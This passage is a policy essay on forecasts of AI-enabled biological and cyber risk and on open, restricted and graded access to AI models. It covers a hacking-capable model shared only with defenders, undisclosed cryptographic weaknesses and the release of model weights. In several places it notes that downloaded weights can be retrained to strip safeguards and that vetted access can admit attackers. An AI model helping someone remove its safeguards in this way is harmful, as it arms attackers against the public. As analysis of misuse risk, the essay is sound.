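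Newer forecasts deal with AI directly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median estimate from 46 experts was a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed over 100,000 people. The median rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

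An AI model's high test scores don't establish that it can help novices do laboratory work. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks that are necessary for reconstructing a virus. Among those who could use AI models as well as the internet, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The median forecasts had been 27% and 12%, respectively. After seeing the results, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also said they would raise it to 0.7% if a later trial found a fivefold advantage for people with AI. The trial used models from the summer of 2025, so it is poor evidence of how much current AI can help a novice.

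*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a broader survey, is more alarming. Its 272 experts gave several kinds of AI risk, including weapons and cyberattacks, more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, even with practical safeguards. But the examples of a catastrophe included $100 billion in financial losses as well as a million deaths, so the figure isn't an estimate of pandemic risk.

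If we count only deaths, none of these forecasts would overturn Clancy's result. An epidemic with a 1.5% chance of occurring each year would have to kill about 700 million people on average to reach his break-even mortality. The case for slowing science therefore depends mainly on the chance that a pandemic ends civilisation, for which the evidence is weakest.

### Whether growth brings safety

Clancy gives the superforecasters about a 75% chance of being right. If the experts are right instead, he sees even odds that slowing science is already too late to help, and even odds that faster science would lower the risk of extinction by producing defences sooner. This leaves a chance of

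25% × 50% × 50% ≈ 6%

that faster science isn't worth the risk. He doesn't weigh this 6% against the value of the future, because he distrusts models that go so far beyond historical experience.

A 6% chance of an added risk of one in 4,375 is a risk of about one in 70,000. If a year of science is worth ten days of life for everyone, a pause is better once the future is worth more than 700,000 days, or about 1,900 years, of present welfare. Many people would value the future more than that. But Clancy's odds also imply at least an equal chance that faster science makes extinction less likely. If the benefit in those cases is as large as the harm in the others, the benefit offsets the harm, however much the future is worth.

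Some economists think faster growth usually makes humanity safer in the long run. Aschenbrenner's model relies on richer societies spending more on safety. Jones (2016) had already derived this pattern in *Life and Growth* from standard assumptions about what people value. Clancy notes that health has taken a rising share of spending and research in rich countries, which fits the theory but doesn't prove it.

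In the 2020 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner concluded that even a short period of stagnation could substantially reduce humanity's chance of long-term survival, because it would delay this move towards safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) extended the argument and tied risk directly to technology, which answers Thorstad's complaint that Aschenbrenner had treated consumption as the source of danger.

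Suppose technology has to pass through a stage in which the yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.1%. If the stage lasts 50 years, the total risk is about 5%. Doubling the speed of progress shortens the stage to 25 years and reduces the risk to about 2.5%. If progress stops during the stage, the 0.1% yearly risk continues indefinitely, and a catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain.

Faster progress can still raise the risk in the coming decades, because the dangerous stage begins sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that people concerned with the short term may therefore have a reason to slow technology down. If they are right, a follower of maxipok should often want faster progress and accept more danger now, so the rule could increase near-term deaths by encouraging science as well as by restricting it.

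Their conclusion depends on the danger coming from having a technology, but it may instead come from developing one, as when a laboratory creates a new virus or a company switches on an AI system with unknown effects. Suppose the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. When ζ is 1, each step carries the same risk at any speed, so going faster doesn't directly change the total risk. When ζ is 2, doubling the speed makes each year four times as dangerous but halves the years needed for the same progress, so the total risk doubles. Rushed experiments seem likely to fit this second case, because researchers don't have time to learn from one before starting the next.

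Acceleration can also backfire if safety improves at a pace that doesn't depend on how fast technology grows, perhaps because treaties take decades to negotiate. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the yearly risk is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)², where t is time in years. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the risks add up to 2 over all future time, and the chance of surviving forever is e^−2, or about 14%. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the risks add up without limit and the chance is zero.

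Rich societies may also fail to buy safety. A commenter on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objects that states develop dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and that wealth doesn't remove this fear. Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that people might hand control of the economy to AI systems before they realise that growth is dangerous. If the systems' goals could not then be changed, society might never turn towards safety.

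The argument also requires the value of extra wealth to fall quickly as people get richer. In a later paper on AI, Jones finds that the answer depends heavily on this assumption. If the benefit of income grows with its logarithm, as Clancy assumes, people should accept large risks. On Clancy's scale, a year of life at today's average income is worth 2 units, and a tenfold rise in income adds 2.3. Someone who cared only about their own welfare would accept up to a 53% chance of death for that rise. Few people would take that gamble, which suggests that the logarithm overstates the value of becoming rich.

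The forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* includes another objection, that the case for acceleration may fail if the most dangerous stage is still ahead and dangerous enough. Suppose the present risk is one in 10,000 per year and the next stage carries a total risk of 10%. Humanity could wait about a thousand years before the accumulated risk of waiting matched the risk of going ahead. Waiting forever would still be fatal, but a ten-year pause would add only about 0.1 percentage points of risk, so it would be worthwhile if safety work during the pause cut the later risk from 10% to 9.8%.

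In the latest version, from December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner are more cautious about speed. They now say that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. This is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but present growth could still be faster than the safest rate.

There is some evidence that research increases in response to danger. Funding for the main American institute for infectious disease research rose sharply after the AIDS epidemic began, and again when officials feared bioterrorism. After May 2020, about 5% of new scientific papers concerned COVID-19. The tournament's experts also seem to expect the risk to peak. Clancy infers from their answers that the yearly chance of a major engineered pandemic is 0.41% between 2030 and 2050 and 0.13% after that. However, two of the three surges in research came after a disease had started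 killing people, which would be too late if the first engineered pandemic ended civilisation.

### Developing protection first

People can slow some kinds of research without slowing all of science. Differential technology development means advancing protective technology faster than dangerous technology, for example by funding vaccines and delaying methods for making viruses more contagious. Bostrom proposed the idea in 2002. If it works, humanity could get many of the benefits of research with less of the danger.

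In a 1955 essay that Clancy quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". Attempts to keep military science apart from open science had worked for perhaps five years at a time. He thought people would have to stop all technological progress to stop the harmful part for good. Clancy replies that five years could be very valuable if AI is about to transform the world, since defences might arrive within that time.

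Cremer and Kemp also doubt that governments can separate protective from dangerous technology. The selective bans they prefer face the same difficulty, because regulators must still decide which research is dangerous. But they cite a treaty that forbids only hostile uses of weather modification, which suggests that some separation is possible.

Separation works better for some technologies than for others. Air filters, masks and wastewater monitoring are of almost no use to an attacker. Vaccine research is closer to von Neumann's description, since much of it is dual-use. The Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* recommends investing in AI for several kinds of protection. Tracing the source of a pathogen and checking orders for synthetic DNA mainly help defenders. Drug development is more ambiguous, because AI tools that design helpful proteins might also design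 harmful ones.

In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) argues for building several layers of defence now, before AI makes biological weapons much easier to produce. Scientists have already used AI to create new viruses. The 2025 forecasts suggest that such defences could matter more than delay. The median expert put the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% with protections against misuse of AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders.

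Compared with the 0.3% baseline, a one-year delay in that AI capability would avoid 0.95 percentage points of risk once. The safeguards would avoid 0.85 points every year they worked, so within two years they would avoid more risk than the delay. They also wouldn't delay medicine, apart from the time honest laboratories spend on checks. But these figures are only experts' guesses, and the safeguards would do less if people could download equally capable models and remove the protections.

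In Clancy's model, science that arrives a year early adds one year of danger. With a 2% yearly chance that the world changes completely, the dangerous period lasts about 50 years on average, so a lasting cut of about 2% in the yearly risk of extinction would offset the extra year of danger. General improvements in science probably wouldn't achieve this. Clancy estimates that a year of ordinary progress lowers the normal risk of death by only 0.26%, and he assumes a similar effect on engineered pandemics.

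Research aimed at protection could do much better, since the safeguards in the 2025 forecasts cut the chance of an epidemic by about two-thirds. Clancy therefore recommends treating faster science and lower risk as separate goals, each with its own policies, much as a government can promote economic growth and subsidise clean energy at the same time. He makes an exception for fields where the danger is unusually clear, such as gain-of-function research. But safeguards against novices may do little to prevent extinction. A state weapons programme can make its own DNA and train its own scientists, and may be more able than any novice to produce a virus that ends civilisation.

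## Open and restricted access to AI research and models

Safeguards on one AI model achieve little if people can download another that is just as capable and has none. AI developers therefore have to decide, much like a biologist with a hazardous result, whether to give research and models to everyone, share them with selected users, or keep them private. For example, a model that finds security flaws in software could help a hospital repair its systems or help criminals break into them.

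### When publication helps attackers more

The debate began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and product reviews, so it held back the full version and released the model in stages. Critics said that bad actors could easily build such a model, and that defenders needed one to study. They borrowed these arguments from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually warn the software's maker and then publish it. Two master's students at Brown University released their own copy of GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile.

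Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether the comparison with software holds. The offence-defence balance normally describes how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend. They apply it to a piece of knowledge, and ask several questions about it:

- Would attackers or defenders get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing it from others?
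- Could they understand it and put it to use?
- If it became public, how many more people would work on a defence?
- Is an effective defence possible, and how hard would it be to get it to everyone who needs it?

Publication helps attackers most if they are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone", and it depends on what is released. A new idea mainly helps skilled teams, ready-made code helps less skilled ones, and a trained model helps people who can't afford to train their own.

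Openness about software flaws works well because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. It also works because attackers have a good chance of finding a flaw on their own. Few other weaknesses have all these features. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Instructions for enriching uranium help someone make a bomb without helping anyone build a better shelter.

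Misuse of AI often exploits human habits, which are harder to change than code. Criminals have used an AI-generated voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, which worked because people recognise one another by voice. Detection software might help, but it would have to monitor calls and would sometimes flag real people. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They consider only security, so research that makes misuse worse may still be worth publishing for its other benefits.

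*The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) traces much of the disagreement to different beliefs about the facts. People disagree about whether misuse is a greater danger than a few rich laboratories and nations controlling AI, whether restrictions work, and how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive. Someone who expected such systems soon had a reason in 2019 to agree on rules for release while the models were still fairly harmless.

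### How restriction can leave a flaw open for longer

Suppose a researcher finds a software flaw that takes 60 days to fix. If the researcher publishes it at once, attackers can use it for all 60 days. If the researcher tells only the defenders, and attackers take 40 days to find the flaw themselves, the attackers can use it for only 20 days. But a smaller group of defenders may work more slowly. If they take 120 days to fix the flaw, attackers can use it for 80 days instead of 60, so restriction has backfired.

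| Who learns of the flaw | Attackers know from | Fix ready | Days of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Day 0 | Day 60 | 60 |
| Defenders first | Day 40 | Day 60 | 20 |
| Defenders first, but the fix takes longer | Day 40 | Day 120 | 80 |

In general, let F be the time a fix takes after publication, R the time it takes under restriction, and A the time attackers need to find the flaw themselves. Restriction shortens the exposure if

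R < F + A.

The limit here is 60 + 40, or 100 days. If attackers already know about the flaw, A is zero, and restriction helps only if it makes the fix faster. If they would never find it, restriction is safer no matter how long the fix takes.

Counting only days of exposure can be misleading, however, because publication also increases the number of attackers. If 20 groups could use a published flaw but only one would find it unaided, attackers would have 1,200 group-days with publication and 80 with even the slow restricted fix. Restriction would be much safer, unless the one group was a hostile state that could do more damage than the other 19 together.

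Someone following maxipok might accept leaving people exposed to attacks for longer if they thought that keeping a flaw-finding AI model private lowered existential risk even slightly. If it doesn't, people suffer the extra attacks without any reduction in existential risk.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

By 2026 AI had become very good at finding flaws in software, the field where openness was supposed to work best. In April Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit such flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic did not release the model to the public but offered it to selected defenders, with up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists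 eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

Publishing every flaw at once would have been reckless, because nobody could have fixed them in time. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May, the company had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, who had patched 75. Maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained, but some were so overloaded that they asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. There were too few people to check and repair flaws, so adding people who only looked for them would have made the shortage worse.

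Wider access can also speed up repairs. In three weeks, companies used a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says this went faster largely because the companies were fixing their own code. That total isn't directly comparable with the 75 patches, which cover only serious flaws. Still, the two figures suggest that restriction does the most harm when it excludes people who could repair their own systems.

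Billions of people use the partners' software, so many who never had access to Mythos gained some protection from it. Organisations that depend on specialised software gained less. Power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware were poorly represented until June, when Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners, and Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model, and how worried should we be?* reports that German banks were consulting the authorities about the risks. Only about 200 organisations had access after the expansion, although Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools.

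Anthropic expected many rivals to have similar models within six to 12 months. But on 9 June, a week after saying that it had yet to develop strong enough safeguards, it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. The original partners therefore had a head start of about nine weeks on the public, and the newest partners had one week. The released model's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Defenders keep much of their advantage only if these safeguards stop attackers from using the model's most dangerous abilities.

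The effect of the restriction also depends on what attackers could already do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of how well a model can exploit flaws, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 262% above their 2025 baseline, but Project Glasswing had also greatly increased spending on the search. In curl, a heavily checked code library, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

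The startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had advertised. Recognising a flaw that someone else has found is easier than discovering one in millions of lines of code, so this doesn't show that attackers already had an equivalent of Mythos. But if attackers could find many flaws with existing tools, withholding Mythos mainly slowed them in exploiting those flaws. That delay is still valuable, because an attack requires both finding a flaw and exploiting it.

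### Secret weaknesses in cryptography

Replacing a cryptographic algorithm can take years, so the timing of disclosure matters even more than for a software flaw. In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks its researchers had discovered with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that one significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The attacks affected no system in use, so publishing them exposed nobody. ACS's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* reports that NIST, the American standards institute, then dropped HAWK from consideration. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at this work, because the world was still choosing its new algorithms.

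On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies said the public faced no immediate threat. They didn't name the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret.

Keeping the attack methods secret seems right, because replacement standards already exist and defenders can switch to them without knowing how the attacks work. In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, the methods are like instructions for enriching uranium, far more useful for attack than for defence.

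But defenders need to know what to replace. OpenAI and Anthropic can plan their own move, which they expect to finish in the first half of 2027, with full knowledge of the weaknesses. Engineers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, however, say in *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* that nobody had told them the nature of the discoveries, so they assume that a well-resourced state might now be able to break at least one widely used system. CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* reports that both companies are moving away from P-256, an elliptic curve that several outside cryptographers suspect. Just over half of the web certificates issued the month before contained a P-256 key. Browser makers may be hurrying to replace the wrong system if that suspicion is wrong. If it is right, withholding the name has not hidden the target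 from attackers, and defenders have still had to guess.

Suppose websites could replace the affected algorithm within 12 months if they knew which it was, and attackers would take nine months to rediscover the weakness. Publishing everything would leave websites exposed for 12 months. Secrecy would leave them exposed for three months if replacement still took 12, but for 15 if uncertainty about what to replace stretched the work to 24. Naming the algorithm but withholding the method could be better than either, although attackers would know where to look and would find the weakness sooner.

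The nine months may be optimistic, given that two companies have already found weaknesses separately. The companies also argue in their statement, partly to defend their own work, that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. According to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, the National Security Agency had asked them to limit such research to small teams that coordinate closely with it. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) says they appear to be continuing their tests. But if adversaries are close behind, the companies have less reason to withhold details from defenders for long.

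Secrecy can also cause panic. In November Anthropic had privately shown cryptographers a different result, a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. Before the company published it, rumours spread that AI had broken the encryption that banks use. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, quotes Elliot Glazer, who called the secrecy shameful and blamed it for the panic. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, would have preferred people to wait for the disclosure instead of speculating. The outside cryptographers found no practical threat, so the delay protected little, but nobody could be confident of that until the cryptographers had checked.

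Those cryptographers also urged AI companies to share which systems had resisted attack and how hard the companies had tried to break them. This would help defenders choose replacements, though a complete list of surviving systems would also reveal which ones had been broken.

### Releasing a model's weights

A company that keeps a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, improve the safeguards and close a criminal's account. It gives up that control if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then download the model and retrain it to remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. One developer's decision is enough to create this danger, as in the unilateralist's curse.

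Supporters of open weights answer that a release should count as dangerous only if it adds to what people can already do with search engines and existing models. OpenAI tried to measure this in August 2025, before it released the weights of gpt-oss. Its researchers retrained the model to be as capable as possible at hacking and at tasks related to biological threats. The retrained model was weaker than o3, one of the company's closed models, and may have improved only slightly on other open models in biology. This is useful evidence that the release added little, but it gives only limited reassurance about the total danger, since o3 had already matched top virologists on a test of laboratory problems.

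The trial described earlier, in which AI didn't help novices complete laboratory tasks, is also evidence against a large added risk, but only for models released around the same time as gpt-oss.

Measuring only the risk added by each release can also hide a large cumulative increase. Suppose each new release raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by 10% of its previous level. Every developer can truthfully say that its own model makes little difference, but after ten releases the chance is 2.6 times as high. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, and ignore the possibility that someone else will soon publish the same thing. This avoids the gradual increase if developers all follow the rule, but a rival may not. If a rival is certain to release an equivalent model next month, holding back delays the added risk by only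 a month.

Developers may be able to make some open models safer by removing dangerous material from their training data. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained several small models on text from which they had removed material related to biological weapons. It was then very hard to teach the models the missing knowledge, although they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it. Removing hacking ability this way would be much harder. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general coding and reasoning skills, which are among the main things people want from a model.

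One argument for openness is that it spreads power. If only a few companies and governments have the best models, everyone else depends on their judgement and goodwill. Anthropic reported that in 2026 the American government issued an export-control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A defender who relied on either model could have lost it, whereas nobody can switch off a model that people have downloaded. But openness also equips powerful institutions. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, note that both the American and the Chinese armed forces reportedly use Meta's openly released Llama models.

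Restriction also weakens outside scrutiny. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who complained that Anthropic was advertising a powerful model that others couldn't evaluate. Some outsiders could evaluate it, including Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. But others concluded that Mythos was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, partly because some published tests had used an earlier, weaker version, and Epoch AI had to distinguish the two versions. If the model had been openly available, anyone could have checked these claims.

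These benefits can matter more than a small reduction in existential risk. Suppose that keeping weights private lowers existential risk by 0.1 percentage points but adds three percentage points to the chance that a few companies or governments control AI permanently, which would make the future 5% less valuable. The expected loss is 3% × 5%, or 0.15% of the future's value, which is more than the 0.1% gained from the lower existential risk. As in the world government example, maxipok would still favor the option with the lower existential risk, here keeping the weights private, unless permanent control would make the future almost worthless. Nobody has reliable estimates of either probability, so the rule can't settle the dispute in practice.

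### Graded access

Developers have many options between publishing a model's weights and keeping the model secret. Righetti and Boulanin, writing about robotics, describe openness as a continuum, and most of their examples apply to AI. Developers can release a model in stages, limit what it does for the public, or give access to its full abilities only to people whose identity and purpose they have checked. Righetti and Boulanin think that closing research indiscriminately would be very damaging.

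The leading companies now use several of these methods together. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly in September but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals. Those who qualify get its most capable models, with safeguards that block fewer requests.

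Graded access suits hacking tools well because defenders need to prepare quickly. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Giving defenders the strongest tools first makes R smaller without making A much smaller. Graded access is also easier to reverse than sharing a secret with trusted laboratories, because a company can cut off a user who misuses its model but can't make a recipient forget how to build a virus.

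The main drawback is that no vetting process is perfect. Suppose 10,000 people apply, of whom 1% are attackers and the rest are defenders. If the company rejects 95% of the attackers and 10% of the defenders, it admits five attackers and turns away 990 defenders. Stricter checks would admit fewer attackers but exclude more defenders, especially volunteers and small organisations that can't easily prove who they are. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Project Glasswing as limited to a few major technology companies. More organisations than that took part, but large companies are the easiest for a developer to vet.

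Widening access also makes misuse more likely. If each of 200 organisations has a 0.1% chance per year of letting an attacker use its account, there is an 18% chance that at least one does in a given year. With hundreds of thousands of organisations, this is practically certain. A company can close a stolen account once it notices the theft, but by then the attacker may have found enough flaws to exploit for months.

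Graded access also leaves power with whoever sets the levels. Whittlestone and Ovadya argued that established, legitimate procedures could reduce this problem by stopping laboratories from using the danger of misuse as an excuse to keep their advances to themselves. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for such large security projects. In its October programme, security teams still apply to Anthropic, which also profits from selling the models.
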